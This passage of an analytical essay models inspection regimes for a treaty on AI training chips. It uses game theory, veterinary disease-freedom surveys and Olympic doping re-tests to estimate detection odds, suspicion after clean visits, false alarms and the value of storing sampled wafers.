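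If p is at least one half, an operator that is certain of a visit still prefers to comply. One cell of the earlier table changes, and the operator's gain becomes 1/(1 + 2p), which is 0.33 for perfect visits, 0.40 at p = 75% and 0.50 at p = 50%. If p is below one half, the operator violates even when it knows that inspectors are coming. The inspectorate's best option is then to choose the period by coin toss, and the operator's gain is 1 − p, or 0.90 at p = 10%.

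In that range an operator has no reason to count visits. With four random visits in twelve months and p = 10%, an operator who violates in January succeeds 96.7% of the time, and waiting for the quota to run out does not improve the average. Operators using up the quota is therefore mainly a problem when inspections are good or penalties are severe. If an operator would lose b times as much from discovery as it gains from success, it will not violate when a visit is certain and p is greater than 1/(1 + b). For a government that would lose 20 times as much, that threshold is about 5%, so even a 10% chance of detection per inspection would make it worth waiting until the last visit is over.

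### Announcing the odds

In practice the inspectorate would rather see compliance than expose a violation, because a violation means that the treaty has failed to deter. Suppose, then, that an exposed violation is a loss for the inspectorate, half as large as the loss from an undetected one, instead of the gain assumed so far. In the two-period game the operator then violates more often in period 1, with probability 2/3. Over the whole game, a violation succeeds with probability 5/9, and inspectors expose one with probability 2/9.

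The inspectorate can do better by publicly committing in advance to visit in period 1 with a probability of one third, or very slightly more. The operator then gains nothing by violating early, so it waits. It violates only if the visit comes in period 1, which happens about one time in three, so inspectors never catch a violation. The inspectorate's average loss falls by half, while the operator's gain stays at 1/3.

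Von Stengel proves that, for any number of periods and visits, the operator likewise complies as long as a visit remains. Michael Maschler had found this in the 1960s for a single violation. In *Inspection Games* (1995), Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir consider announced strategies a natural fit for inspections because an inspectorate can openly declare its plans and a violator cannot.

The promise has to be binding, because once the operator complies, a visit finds nothing and the inspectorate would be tempted to save it for later. An operator who expected that would start violating early again. Von Stengel imagines using a roulette wheel, or another device whose odds both sides can check, to decide each period whether inspectors go. Announcing the odds doesn't help after the last visit, so the inspectorate still needs one of the arrangements that keep the quota from running out.

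### The last months of a treaty

In an ordinary year, an operator with a 120-day process has to finish its undeclared wafers before a new inspection quota begins in January. If the treaty is about to expire, no new quota follows, so a run only has to go unseen until the expiry date, and one clear month after the last visit is enough to start it. With four random visits a year, the chance of enough clear time after the last visit is 14% in an ordinary year and 67% in the final year.

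If making the chips would be lawful after the treaty ends, the damage is limited because the operator gains only a head start. The safe period at the end of the final year lasts 1.6 months on average, so a fab that starts its wafers when that period begins would have its chips that much sooner than one that waited for the treaty to expire. Whether this matters depends on how closely the parties are competing.

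Monthly draws keep the chance of a visit at one in three until the last day, but the penalty for cheating can shrink as the treaty nears its end. If the main penalty is that the other side stops complying too, it matters very little a month before both sides are free to stop anyway. To deter an operator, the monthly chance of a perfect visit has to be at least 1/(1 + b), where b is the loss from discovery divided by the gain from success. That is one third when the loss is twice the gain, one half when the two are equal, and 80% when the loss is a quarter of the gain. The inspectorate would therefore have to visit more often as the end approached, or the parties would have to agree on penalties that outlast the treaty.

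The drafters could also let inspections continue for one cycle time after the production limit expires. If a leading-edge wafer needs 120 days, a lot lawfully started after expiry can be only a quarter of the way through its route 30 days later. Inspectors who found a lot much further along would know that the operator had started it too early, unless the fab could show that it had rushed the lot through. This would take one or two extra visits and require the operator to open its production records for a few more months.

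## Disease-freedom surveys: updating suspicion after clean visits

The detection formulas give the chance that inspectors find a violation if there is one. A government reading inspection reports under a chip treaty would need the reverse: the chance that an operator is cheating now, given that inspectors have visited its fab, say, eight times and found nothing. That chance depends on the detection probability, on how likely cheating seemed at the outset, and on the chance that a compliant operator has started cheating since the last visit.

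Veterinary authorities have worked on the same question for about forty years. A country that exports pork must persuade buyers that its herds are free of a disease nobody has found there, even though the disease could arrive next week on a dirty truck.

### Negative tests in Danish pigs

An authority could prove that a disease is absent only by testing every animal with a test that never fails. Since it can't do that, it picks the lowest level of infection it wants to detect, called the *design prevalence*. It then calculates the chance that its survey would have found at least one case if the disease were present at that level. In a fab, the hidden share f corresponds to the design prevalence, and the calculated chance is p.

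The calculation is easy for a well-designed survey, but most countries also have less systematic evidence, such as samples from slaughterhouses, which authorities used to assess only in words. *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources* (Martin, Cameron and Greiner, 2007) shows how to quantify this evidence. The method represents each source as a *scenario tree*. The first branches group the animals by infection risk, and the later ones follow an animal through infection, sampling and testing. Multiplying the probabilities along the branches gives the chance that one sampled animal would reveal the disease. The method then combines all the animals and sources, allows for overlap between them, and carries the result forward from one period to the next.

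Their test case was classical swine fever in Denmark. In 2005 the country tested 25,332 blood samples from adult pigs in 3,528 breeding herds, and none contained antibodies to the virus. The results below assume that 5% of the animals in an infected herd would carry antibodies.

| Share of herds infected | Chance of detection in one month | Probability of freedom after the clean year |
|---|---|---|
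| 0.1% | 18% | 91% |
| 0.5% | 63% | 100% (rounded) |
| 1% | 86% | 100% (rounded) |

If one herd in a thousand were infected, a month of testing would probably miss the disease, but twelve months of testing would miss it only 9% of the time. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, still described scenario trees as the reference method.

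The Danish programme tested more adults and more herds from South Jutland than a proportional sample would have, because infection was more likely among them. This made the programme 1.4 to 1.9 times as sensitive as proportional sampling. Inspectors could likewise concentrate on the product lines where an undeclared run would be easiest to hide. Unlike a virus, however, an operator who learned of the inspectors' preference would hide the run somewhere else.

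### Two steps between visits

*Suspicion*, written y, is the probability that the inspectorate assigns, on its evidence so far, to a violation being under way. Suppose it is 10% before a visit that would expose a violation 30% of the time. In a thousand such cases, 100 operators are cheating and inspectors catch 30 of them. That leaves 970 clean visits, 70 of them to cheating operators, so suspicion after a clean visit is 70/970, or 7.2%. In general, a clean visit changes suspicion from y to

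y(1 − p) / (1 − p·y)

The second step allows for what may happen before inspectors return. If a compliant operator starts a violation between one visit and the next with probability q, the onset rate, suspicion rises by q times the remaining probability of compliance:

y + q(1 − y)

*Important formulae for surveillance* (Sergeant, 2012) gives the same two steps for animal disease, in terms of the probability that a country is disease-free.

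The next table applies them to a fab with a starting suspicion of 10%, p = 30% and q = 1%. If one wafer in a hundred is undeclared and the test recognises half of those, inspectors need to test 72 wafers from different lots at each visit to have a 30% chance of detecting the violation. The last column gives the cumulative detection probability for a violation present since before the first visit.

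| Visit | Suspicion before | Suspicion after a clean result | Cumulative detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 7.2% | 30% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 5.8% | 51% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 4.8% | 66% |
| 5 | 5.1% | 3.6% | 83% |
| 10 | 3.6% | 2.6% | 97% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 2.4% | 99.9% |

The first clean visits reduce suspicion the most, while the second ten together reduce it by only about a quarter of a percentage point. If a compliant operator could never start cheating (q = 0), twenty clean visits would bring suspicion below one in ten thousand.

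### Why suspicion stops falling

Suspicion settles where the two steps cancel out, so that it is the same before one visit as before the next. That requires

y = q + (1 − q) · y(1 − p) / (1 − p·y)

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives p·y² − (p + q)·y + q = 0, which factorises into (p·y − q)(y − 1) = 0. One solution is certainty, y = 1. The other is

y = q / p

When q is smaller than p, repeated clean visits move suspicion towards q/p from any starting point below 100%. In the example, q/p is 3.3%, and a hundred more clean visits would not lower that limit. The derivation assumes that a violation continues once it has begun.

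The ratio arises because a new violation goes undetected for 1/p visits on average. The inspectorate must therefore always allow for violations that began during roughly the last 1/p intervals, with probability q of one beginning in each interval.

The cumulative detection probability tends to 100% because it is calculated for a single violation that is present at every visit. Suspicion also covers a violation that began last week, about which the earlier visits provide no evidence. Once suspicion has settled at 3.3%, about 29% of it comes from violations that started since the last visit, and only 3% from violations that have gone undetected through ten or more visits. If a treaty body reported a 99.9% detection probability after twenty clean visits, the figure would be correct for a violation as old as the treaty, but it would mislead anyone who took it as the chance that the fab is compliant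 today.

Veterinary software can be used to calculate the same limit. In an example from RDocumentation, a site that hosts manuals for the statistical language R, a disease has a 2% chance of entering a country each year, and a yearly survey has a 60% chance of detecting it if it is present. Confidence that the country is disease-free starts at 50%, reaches 98.6% after nine years of clean surveys, and stays there. In a second example, the disease has a 10% chance of entering each year, and the survey needs a 69% chance of detection to keep confidence above 95% after each clean result. Just before each survey, confidence cannot reach 95% however sensitive the surveys are, because the disease had a 10% chance of entering during the year.

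Suspicion is highest just before a visit. Sergeant gives the detection probability, p, needed to keep confidence above a target at that moment. In terms of suspicion, p is q divided by the highest suspicion the authority will accept. With q = 1%, a limit of 5% requires p = 20%, or 45 wafers per visit on the earlier assumptions. A limit of 2% requires p = 50%, or 139 wafers. A limit of 1% would require p = 100%, meaning certain detection at every visit.

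With p = 10%, the value used in most of the earlier fab examples, q/p is 10%. An inspectorate that started with 10% suspicion would still have 10% after a decade of clean visits. One that started at 1% would grow more suspicious with every clean visit, because the chance of a new violation would raise suspicion more than the visit lowered it. If q is at least as large as p, suspicion climbs towards certainty even if inspectors never find anything.

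Dividing the same number of wafers among more visits lowers suspicion only slightly, because shorter intervals reduce both p and q. With 84 wafers tested a year and an onset rate of 1% a quarter, suspicion settles at 11.5% with one annual visit, 10% with quarterly visits and 9.7% with monthly ones. Testing more wafers or using a better test would lower it further.

Short campaigns need a different calculation, because their chips stay in use after the violation ends. Suppose each interval has a 1% chance of containing a campaign that is present at one visit, and that the visit catches it 30% of the time. A clean visit then leaves a 0.7% chance that the interval contained a campaign. Over 40 clean visits, or ten years at four a year, the chance that at least one campaign escaped is 25%, and it keeps rising for as long as the treaty lasts. For an agreement meant to limit the stock of AI chips,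 this figure may matter more than the chance that a violation is under way now.

### What to do after an alarm

These formulas assume that inspectors never raise a false alarm. Meletis and colleagues explain that this is reasonable for a rare disease because veterinarians investigate every positive result until they confirm it or show it to be false. *Combining information from surveys of several species*, which uses the method to assess whether Nordic countries were free of a tapeworm, therefore treats the follow-up tests as part of each survey.

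An alarm can be expensive before it is resolved. The Pig Site's *Danish Tests for Swine Fever Prove Negative* (2003) reported that the pork exporter Danish Crown closed one of its biggest slaughterhouses that September after receiving a dead pig with signs of swine fever, and closed a second plant the same week over another pig. Laboratory tests found no virus in the first case, and preliminary results in the second were also negative.

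A chip treaty would produce false alarms too. If a visit to a compliant fab has a false alarm probability of a = 1%, the chance of at least one false alarm in 40 visits is 1 − 0.99^40, or 33%. If the treaty covered 50 compliant fabs, inspectors would make 2,000 visits in the decade and raise about 20 false alarms.

The higher the suspicion before an alarm, the more likely the alarm is genuine. With suspicion at 3.3%, a visit has about a 1% chance of producing a genuine alarm (0.033 × 0.30) and about a 1% chance of producing a false one (0.967 × 0.01). Suspicion after an alarm is therefore about 51%, so a government that treated the alarm as proof would be wrong almost half the time.

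Once suspicion has settled at q/p, the chance of a genuine alarm at each visit is p times q/p, or q. An alarm is then correct with probability roughly q/(q + a), whatever the value of p. Testing more wafers reveals violations sooner, but it does not make an alarm more credible unless the false-alarm rate a also falls. For an alarm to be 95% reliable when q is 1%, a would have to be about 0.05%, or one false alarm in some 1,800 visits. No single examination of a wafer is likely to be that accurate, so inspectors would have to reach that rate by checking again.

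Ordinary extra visits lower suspicion slowly. Starting from 51%, inspectors would need ten clean visits to bring it back to 3.3%, with the visits so close together that q hardly matters. A follow-up aimed at the cause of the alarm is much more efficient. Suppose that, if the alarm is genuine, half the wafers of the suspect product are undeclared and the test detects half of those. Each wafer then has a 25% chance of exposing the run, and ten wafers from different lots have a 94% chance. If all ten are clean, suspicion drops from 51% to 5.5%, which is still above its level before the alarm and would justify an earlier visit next time.

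The follow-up test has to be independent of the first. If an unusual but lawful design caused the alarm, the same test will raise it again on every wafer of that design, and the repeated false alarms will look like confirmation. Repeating a test is also useless against a disguise it cannot detect.

Veterinarians can usually go back to the herd for a second test, but a fab operator with something to hide would want the suspect wafers gone by then. The treaty should let inspectors seal the suspect lots on the day of the alarm, much as the Danes closed the slaughterhouse before the laboratory reported its results. Operators also need protection, because a third of compliant fabs would have at least one false alarm in ten years. A short deadline for the retest would help, as would a rule that an alarm does not count as a breach until a second, different test confirms it.

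### Operators who choose when to cheat

The onset rate, q, came from the study of viruses, which arrive whether or not anybody is testing for them. *Quantitative assessment of the likelihood of the introduction of classical swine fever* estimated that the virus would enter Denmark once in about 130 years (range 46 to 280) if farmers and hauliers kept cleaning returning livestock trucks to a very high standard, and once in about five years if they stopped. With the 18% monthly chance of detection, p, in the Danish case, q/p is 0.4% with clean trucks and 9% with dirty ones. So q depends on people's conduct even for a virus, and negative blood tests give little warning that truck cleaning has lapsed.

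Denmark could nevertheless consider testing less. Boklund, Dahl and Alban (2013), in *Assessment of confidence in freedom from Aujeszky's disease and classical swine fever*, investigated whether the country needed as many samples as it was taking, which for swine fever was 37,414 in 2008. Assuming one introduction in 130 years, a 6.4% monthly chance of detection would keep suspicion at or below 1%. Testing less would not make the virus more likely to be introduced, but a fab operator who noticed a similar cut in inspections might decide to start an undeclared run. The operator chooses q, and that choice depends on what the operator expects inspectors to do.

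*Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game* (Lukyanov 2025), later revised and retitled *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, models this kind of learning. A firm is either committed to compliance or willing to cheat when cheating benefits it. An inspector is either able to audit often or constrained, for example by lack of staff. Both sides see whether an audit takes place, but only an audit can reveal what the firm has done.

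A period without an audit gives the inspector no information about the firm, but it gives the firm evidence about how capable the inspector is. In one of Lukyanov's numerical examples, a constrained inspector audits 2% of the time, and a capable one 80% of the time at full effort. If the firm thinks the two equally likely, it expects an audit with probability 41%. After one period without an audit, the firm thinks the inspector is 83% likely to be constrained, and the expected audit probability falls to 15%. A clean audit would have raised it to 78%. In a single period, the firm gains by cheating whenever that probability is below 22%.

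Lukyanov proves that enough missed audits lead a willing firm to cheat even while a capable inspector is trying as hard as it can. He calls this a capacity trap. In the notation used here, q has risen sharply, but the inspectorate has learned nothing that would change its own estimate of q. An inspectorate that kept using q = 1% would be too confident just when the operator was most tempted to cheat.

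The number of consecutive missed audits the proofs require depends on how much the players care about the future. In the same example, seven guarantee the trap if both sides value the next period half as much as the current one, but the guarantee takes 575 if they value it 90% as much and 9,892 if they value it 99% as much. The trap may begin sooner than these figures suggest, and Lukyanov does not claim that firms usually reach it. He also assumes that both sides know how likely an audit is to detect a violation. A fab operator might instead learn this from the visits, since one who has hidden a run through three of them has reason to think p is low.

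An operator learns something from a missed audit only because the two kinds of inspector audit at different rates. Monthly draws with a public randomising device come close to a fixed rate that is the same for both, and they also stop the operator from counting the visits left. The operator must still believe that inspectors will come when the draw requires it, and a few cancelled trips would undermine that belief. Lukyanov also found that, for the same average audit rate, it helps to raise the lowest rate and reduce the highest. If the rates in his example were 15% and 67%, the expected probability of an audit would be 30% after one missed audit and would fall below 22% only after two. For a chip treaty, this favours a guaranteed minimum budget for inspections over a larger one that legislators might cut.

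Veterinarians have a partial answer to the objection that q is a choice. Meletis and colleagues consider it "almost impossible" to estimate the probability of introduction from data, because there are too few comparable cases. They suggest treating it as a belief that may have good reasons behind it. The inspectorate can likewise treat q as its own probability that an operator who has complied until now will start before the next visit. Both steps then remain valid however the operator decides.

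The inspectorate's estimate of q, the probability that cheating begins in a given period, can change over time. The R function *pfree.calc*, which does these calculations for animal disease, accepts a different introduction probability for each period. Suppose the inspectorate raises q from 1% to 5% for the last four quarterly visits of a treaty, because the penalty for cheating shrinks as expiry approaches. Suspicion is 7% before the first of those visits and rises to 10%, 12% and 13% before the next three, even though all four are clean.

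A long clean record can also be evidence about q itself. Suppose half of all operators never cheat and the other half start cheating with probability 2% per interval, so the average is 1%. Suspicion again begins at 3.3%, but each clean visit makes it slightly more likely that this operator never cheats. After 40 clean visits, or ten years of quarterly inspections, suspicion is 2.1%, so the record has lowered the floor by little more than a third.

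A patient operator could defeat this reasoning by complying until cheating became worthwhile. Circumstances can also change. The clean inspections in Iraq before August 1990 were evidence about a government that had not yet invaded Kuwait. Whoever sets q for a fab has to consider the price of AI chips and relations between the parties as well as past inspection results.

The inspectorate should also avoid cutting visits when suspicion is low, because an operator could then comply for a few years to get fewer visits, then cheat. It would do better to base the number of routine visits on the detection probability the treaty needs. Suspicion is more useful for deciding how to respond to an alarm, or whether to pay for extra visits when circumstances change.

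### Agreeing on a starting point

Rival governments would not agree on how much to suspect each other. Veterinary software settles the matter by convention, and *pfree.calc* starts from a 50% probability of freedom unless the user enters another figure. The choice matters less than one might expect. With p = 30% and q = 1%, three very different starting points soon lead to similar results:

| Suspicion at the start | Before the 10th visit | Before the 20th visit |
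|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.2% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 7.2% | 3.5% |

Disagreement over the onset rate q does not fade in this way. After the same clean visits, a government that puts the other side's q at 0.1% will settle at 0.3% suspicion, and one that puts it at 5% will settle at 17%. Negotiators would do better to focus on q than on the starting figure. They could write a single q into the treaty for every party. Each government would probably think it too high for itself and too low for its rival, but a common value would at least stop either from changing it after an unwelcome result.

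The inspectorate could also leave beliefs out of its reports and publish multipliers for each government to apply to its own odds of a violation (the probability of a violation divided by the probability of compliance). A clean visit multiplies these odds by 1 − p, or slightly more when false alarms are possible, and an alarm multiplies them by p/a, which is 30 in the example. A single alarm would raise one government's probability of a violation from 1% to 23%, and a more distrustful government's from 50% to 97%. Since they would draw opposite conclusions from the same finding, the treaty would have to specify the follow-up in advance.

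The multipliers depend on p and a, which the parties can test. They could hide marked wafers among ordinary ones in a cooperating fab and count how many the inspectors find. The count would still depend on how well the marked wafers imitated a real undeclared run.

For trade in animals, Meletis and colleagues distinguish rules that prescribe what a country must do, such as how many animals it tests, from *output-based standards*, which prescribe the confidence it must reach and let it choose how. Official malaria guidelines ask for three years without a reported case, and Stresman, Cameron and Drakeley (2017), in *Freedom from Infection*, calculated how much confidence such a record gives. If a local health service detects 5% of infections each month, three clean years give 99% confidence that there are fewer than three infections, and it takes five years to be equally confident that there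 are fewer than two. A chip treaty that specified only the number of visits, such as four a year, would have the same weakness, because the confidence gained from a clean year would depend on how many wafers the inspectors tested and how well.

An inspectorate could report that suspicion was below an agreed level without certifying compliance. The European Union made a similar change for classical scrapie, a disease of sheep and goats that is very hard to detect in live animals. Its members could once claim to be free of the disease, but *Evaluation of the application of Slovenia* notes that a 2013 regulation replaced "free" with "negligible risk", because nobody can prove absence.

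Importing countries also check for themselves. In 2017 APHIS, the American animal health agency, began periodically reviewing the disease status it had granted to foreign regions, according to its *Status Review of Denmark for Classical Swine Fever, Foot and Mouth Disease* (2020). The parties to a chip treaty could run similar reviews if the inspectorate shared its sampling records as well as its conclusions.

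The level of suspicion a government can accept depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Meletis and colleagues describe a third kind of standard, after detection probability and probability of freedom, which weighs each possible error by its consequences. Suppose a government thinks that trusting a cheat would do it 20 times as much harm as wrongly abandoning the agreement. It would do better to leave whenever suspicion exceeded 1 in 21, or 4.8%. With p = 30% and q = 1%, suspicion settles at 3.3% and the government stays. With p = 10%, suspicion settles at 10%, and the government would leave even if every inspection had been clean.

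## Stored doping samples: when every visit misses the same thing

A clean inspection is reassuring only if the inspectors' test could have found the violation. In the formulas so far, each miss is due to chance, so another visit always has some chance of finding the violation. But an athlete who takes a drug that laboratories can't yet detect will pass every test until a better one exists. Olympic officials have some idea how often this happens, because they store athletes' samples and retest some of them years later.

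### A year of random drug tests

Hermann and Henneberg (2014), in *Anti-Doping Systems in Sports are Doomed to Fail*, estimated how likely random tests are to catch an athlete who dopes every week. They multiplied four numbers:

P = W × S × D × T

W is the *detection window*, or how long a drug remains detectable in the body, as a fraction of a week. S is the chance that the laboratory recognises the drug in a sample that contains it. D is 1 for continuous doping and lower for intermittent use. T is the number of tests a year divided by 52. With a 48-hour window, a sensitivity of 40%, continuous doping and about one test a month, they got 0.286 × 0.4 × 1 × 0.25, or 2.9%.

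Hermann and Henneberg treated this 2.9% as the chance that a single test succeeds, and added twelve such chances to get about a 34% chance of detection over 12 tests a year. Compounding them gives 29%. A larger problem is that T already allows for how seldom tests take place, so 2.9% is the chance that a test happens in a given week and succeeds. Once a test is under way, the chance of success is W × S × D, or 11.4%. Twelve such tests would catch the athlete with probability 1 − (1 − 0.114)^12, or 77%.

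The correction also weakens their claim that in a sport with about 2.9% positive tests, the vast majority of athletes must be doping. If each test has an 11.4% chance of catching a doper, a quarter of athletes doping would be enough to produce that rate. According to *The impact of sample retention and further analysis on doping behavior* (Westmattelmann, Sprenger and colleagues, 2025), about 0.7% to 1.2% of tests are positive, and most estimates of the share of athletes who dope lie between 5% and 18%. Dividing the positive rate by 11.4% gives a share of 6% to 11%, which is within that range, while dividing it by 2.9% gives roughly a quarter to two fifths, which is above it.

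An athlete's detection window plays the same role as a wafer's residence time. The next table applies the corrected formula to the windows that Hermann and Henneberg collected, for an athlete who takes one dose a week and faces 12 tests on random days. EPO is a hormone that raises the number of red blood cells.

| Window | Example | Chance per test | Chance over 12 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | Very small doses of EPO | 2.9% | 29% |
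| 48 hours | Common steroids, ordinary doses of EPO | 11.4% | 77% |
| 120 hours | Growth hormone, with newer tests | 28.6% | 98% |

Athletes can therefore protect themselves by taking smaller doses. They can also time their doses, and Hermann and Henneberg suggest that some dope immediately after a test because they don't expect another one soon. Random test dates would make this useless, but an athlete who can count on two days without a test after each one can use a drug with a 48-hour detection window without risking a positive result. Elite British distance runners interviewed for *Racing Clean in a Tainted World* thought that some athletes escaped detection through tiny doses, short detection windows and training camps with few tests.

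The 77% also assumes that the laboratory has an independent 40% chance of detecting the drug in each sample that contains it. If the laboratory instead always recognises four drugs out of ten and never the other six, twelve tests catch a doper only 39% of the time, and no number of tests can raise that above 40%. A single test succeeds equally often in both cases, so its success rate can't be used to tell them apart, but retesting the same sample with a different method can.

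### What the stored samples revealed

The International Olympic Committee (IOC) has kept all samples from its Games since Athens in 2004, according to the International Testing Agency (2023), an independent body that now runs Olympic drug testing. Anti-doping rules at first allowed storage for eight years, then ten years for samples collected from 2015 onwards. A violation found on re-analysis has the same legal effect as one found in the original test.

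The figures below come from three reports. The IOC's *Fight Against Doping* (2019) gives the number of violations found during each Games, IOC (2017) gives the number of tests and the results of the Beijing re-analysis, and the International Testing Agency's *Re-analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012* (2022) gives the final London results.

| | Beijing 2008 | London 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests during the Games | 4,800 | 5,000 |
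| Violations found during the Games | 7 | 9 |
| Samples re-analysed | 1,053 | 2,727 |
| Violations found by re-analysis | 65 | 73 |

The original tests missed about nine in ten of these violations. The true share is probably a little lower, because the IOC's count for the Games themselves leaves out some cases that other bodies decided. Athletes lost 31 medals because of the London findings.

The stored samples already contained the evidence, so unlucky test dates can't explain these misses. Most of the London cases were for anabolic steroids, which laboratories found with a "long-term metabolite" test that didn't exist in 2012. Metabolites are the substances the body breaks a drug down into, and some last much longer than others. Hermann and Henneberg cite one metabolite of the steroid methyltestosterone that stays detectable for 18 to 20 days, compared with about three days for others.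 So the detection window had looked short partly because the older tests were limited.

At least eight athletes appear on the IOC's re-analysis lists for both Games. One of them, the Kazakh weightlifter Ilya Ilin, won gold in Beijing in 2008 and in London in 2012, and the original tests missed his doping both times. The IOC sanctioned him for both in November 2016.

These results are a poor guide to how many athletes doped overall, because officials chose the samples they thought most suspicious. The first 500 or so London re-analyses produced 48 violations, according to the IOC's *The International Olympic Committee reanalyses further London 2012 samples for banned substances*. The remaining 2,200 produced 25. Re-analysis also cannot reveal a drug that the newer test misses.

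At the 2016 Games in Rio, the laboratory had the long-term metabolite test from the start, and later re-analysis found far fewer positives than it had for earlier Games. The International Testing Agency (2026) reported ten positive results from Rio in January 2026 and another in March. The drop is what one would expect if the lack of this test had caused most of the earlier misses, although the choice of samples also differed between Games.

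### A formula for a blind method

Suppose there is a probability b that the inspectors' method cannot detect the kind of concealment the operator uses. If the method is blind, all K visits miss the violation, however many there are. If it isn't, they all miss it with probability (1 − p)^K, as before. The chance of going undetected is therefore:

b + (1 − b)(1 − p)^K

With b = 20%, p = 10% and 40 visits, the probability that every visit misses the violation is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.0148, or 21%. Quarterly visits over ten years therefore have about a 79% chance of detecting it, instead of the 98.5% that the simple formula gives.

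| Visits | b = 0 | b = 5% | b = 20% | b = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 62% | 52% | 33% |
| 22 | 90% | 86% | 72% | 45% |
| 40 | 98.5% | 94% | 79% | 49% |
| 100 | 99.997% | 95% | 80% | 50% |

Cumulative detection probability can never exceed 1 − b. At b = 20%, going from 40 visits to 100 adds barely one percentage point.

Measuring the average success rate of a visit would not reveal the problem. With these figures, a visit to a violating fab succeeds 8% of the time on average (0.80 × 0.10). If the designers compounded that 8% over 40 visits, they would get a 96% chance of detection, which is too high because the visits are not independent. A blind method also limits how far clean visits can lower suspicion. Even if no operator could start cheating later, an initial suspicion of 10% would never fall below 2.2%.

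The operator strongly influences b because it chooses the concealment. In doping, for example, chemists designed the steroid THG to escape the tests. According to *Current anti-doping policy*, laboratories learned of it only in 2003, when somebody anonymously left a syringe of it at a laboratory in Los Angeles. For an athlete using THG before then, b was effectively 100%.

The trials at a cooperating fab that would measure p could also give a rough estimate of b. The parties might ask ten independent teams to each disguise a batch of wafers, then run the inspection many times against each disguise. If inspectors never detected two of the ten disguises, b would be around 20%, with a wide margin of error. A state with more time and money than the teams might still find a disguise that none of them thought of.

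### Changing methods between visits

A second method helps if it has different weaknesses. Suppose two methods each have a 20% chance of being blind, independently of each other, and inspectors alternate between them. After 20 visits with each, the chance that a given method has missed the violation is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.9^20, or 30%, and the chance that both have is 9%. Compared with using one method for all 40 visits, alternating raises detection from 79% to 91% and the ceiling from 80% to 96%. Using both methods at every visit would raise detection to about 95.5% but require twice the laboratory work.

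At a fab, one method might examine the pattern on a wafer under a microscope, and another might compare the machines' logs with the declared production. An operator who disguised the pattern would still have to falsify the logs. Using two methods helps less if one trick defeats both. Two microscopes that show only the top layer of a wafer would both miss anything beneath it, and two comparisons that rely on the operator's records can both fail if those records are false.

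The order of methods should also be unpredictable. An operator who knew that the next visit would involve only microscopes could wait to alter the logs. The IOC keeps its testing plan secret for the same reason.

### Keeping wafers for later tests

Inspectors could also keep their samples, as the Olympic authorities do. No chip treaty has tried this, so its effects at a fab can only be inferred. With 21 wafers from each of 40 visits, the store would hold 840 wafers after ten years, enough to fill 34 ordinary boxes. Inspectors could re-examine them whenever a new method appeared or an informant explained how the operator had disguised its wafers. In Iraq, inspectors learned of the diversion plan only after Hussein Kamel defected. Stored samples would let inspectors act on information that arrives this late.

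If a new method had a 50% chance of overcoming a concealment that had defeated the old one, re-examining all 840 wafers would raise the cumulative detection probability from 79% to about 89%. Inspectors could get part of this benefit by using the new method at later visits if the violation persisted, but not if it was a short campaign that had already ended. Suppose an operator runs a short campaign in the second year that is present at two visits, and the method then in use cannot detect it. If a better method becomes available in the sixth year, testing the stored wafers would give a 19% chance of discovery, the same as if inspectors had used the better method at those two visits.

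Storing samples can't help if inspectors never picked an undeclared wafer. To close that gap, the treaty could require the operator to deposit a die from every lot. Many dies fail their electrical tests and are commercially worthless but still carry the design's pattern, so the deposits might be mostly scrap. A fab that makes 20,000 to 25,000 wafers a month would deposit 800 to 1,000 dies. Inspectors would need to choose the dies themselves or watch the selection on camera, because an operator with a mislabelled lot would otherwise hand in a lawful die from another one.

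Production logs are cheaper to keep. The inspectorate could hold sealed copies, or only a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. With fingerprints, the operator would keep the logs and hand them over on request, and the inspectorate could check whether they matched the originals but not whether the originals were accurate.

Westmattelmann and colleagues simulated how athletes respond when officials store samples. The original test caught a doped athlete 20% of the time, and a re-test did better the longer the sample had been stored. Doping fell as officials kept more samples for longer, but each increase helped less than the one before. The model assumes that tests improve with time, so it is unsurprising that storage works. A fab operator might also get better at concealment, but could not change a wafer that inspectors had already sealed.

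### The price of storage

Stored samples could expose trade secrets, because a finished die carries its customer's entire design and logs reveal how the fab makes it. Competing companies would have their products in the same store for years, and a government might suspect that inspectors were copying them. Keeping the samples at the fab under both sides' seals would reduce that risk, as would a list of the tests that inspectors may perform. But too narrow a list would rule out the new methods that make storage worthwhile.

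*Custody.* A stored sample is evidence only if nobody has tampered with it, and the IOC ordered many of its London re-analyses because of manipulation of the anti-doping system in Russia. Anti-doping rules also specify who may reopen a sample. In New Zealand, the Sport Integrity Commission's *Article 6* gives that power to the organisation that ordered the sample and to the World Anti-Doping Agency. Athletes can ask for a second bottle, the B-sample, to be tested before a finding becomes final. A fab operator could have the same right if inspectors took wafers in pairs.

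Every re-analysis also uses up some of the sample. The IOC had little urine from each athlete, so it preferred to wait for better tests unless it had a good reason to retest sooner. A wafer holds many dies and would allow more attempts, but inspectors would still have to decide which new methods justified cutting one up.

Waiting to re-test a sample improves the chance of finding a violation but postpones the penalty. Westmattelmann and colleagues cite a survey of 146 elite athletes, who considered re-testing only moderately effective, partly because nobody can give back a missed medal ceremony. The Associated Press' *Medalist among 7 athletes caught doping in fresh tests from 2016* (2026) describes an Australian sprinter, Ella Nelson, who narrowly missed the 200-metre final in Rio, the only Olympic event of her career. Almost ten years later, a stored sample from an athlete who had qualified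 ahead of her tested positive.

If inspectors discovered a production run eight years late, its chips would have supplied computing power for most of that time. Storing wafers would deter an operator that feared later punishment, but it would do little to deter one that expected the chips to give it a decisive advantage first. Inspectors could shorten the delay by re-examining wafers from the most suspicious lots first, much as the International Testing Agency began its Rio programme with athletes who were still competing.

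The store also has to outlast the treaty. In October 2026 the Court of Arbitration for Sport disqualified a wrestler's results from the 2016 Games, according to the International Testing Agency's *The ITA acknowledges CAS ADD decision disqualifying results of wrestler Soslan Daurov*. If a chip treaty lasted ten years and its store closed on the final day, the last wafers would get no second examination. To apply the Olympic rule of ten years from collection, the parties would have to keep paying for the store and accepting its findings for a decade after the production limit ended.

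## A ten-year ban on training chips: visits and wafers needed at a fab

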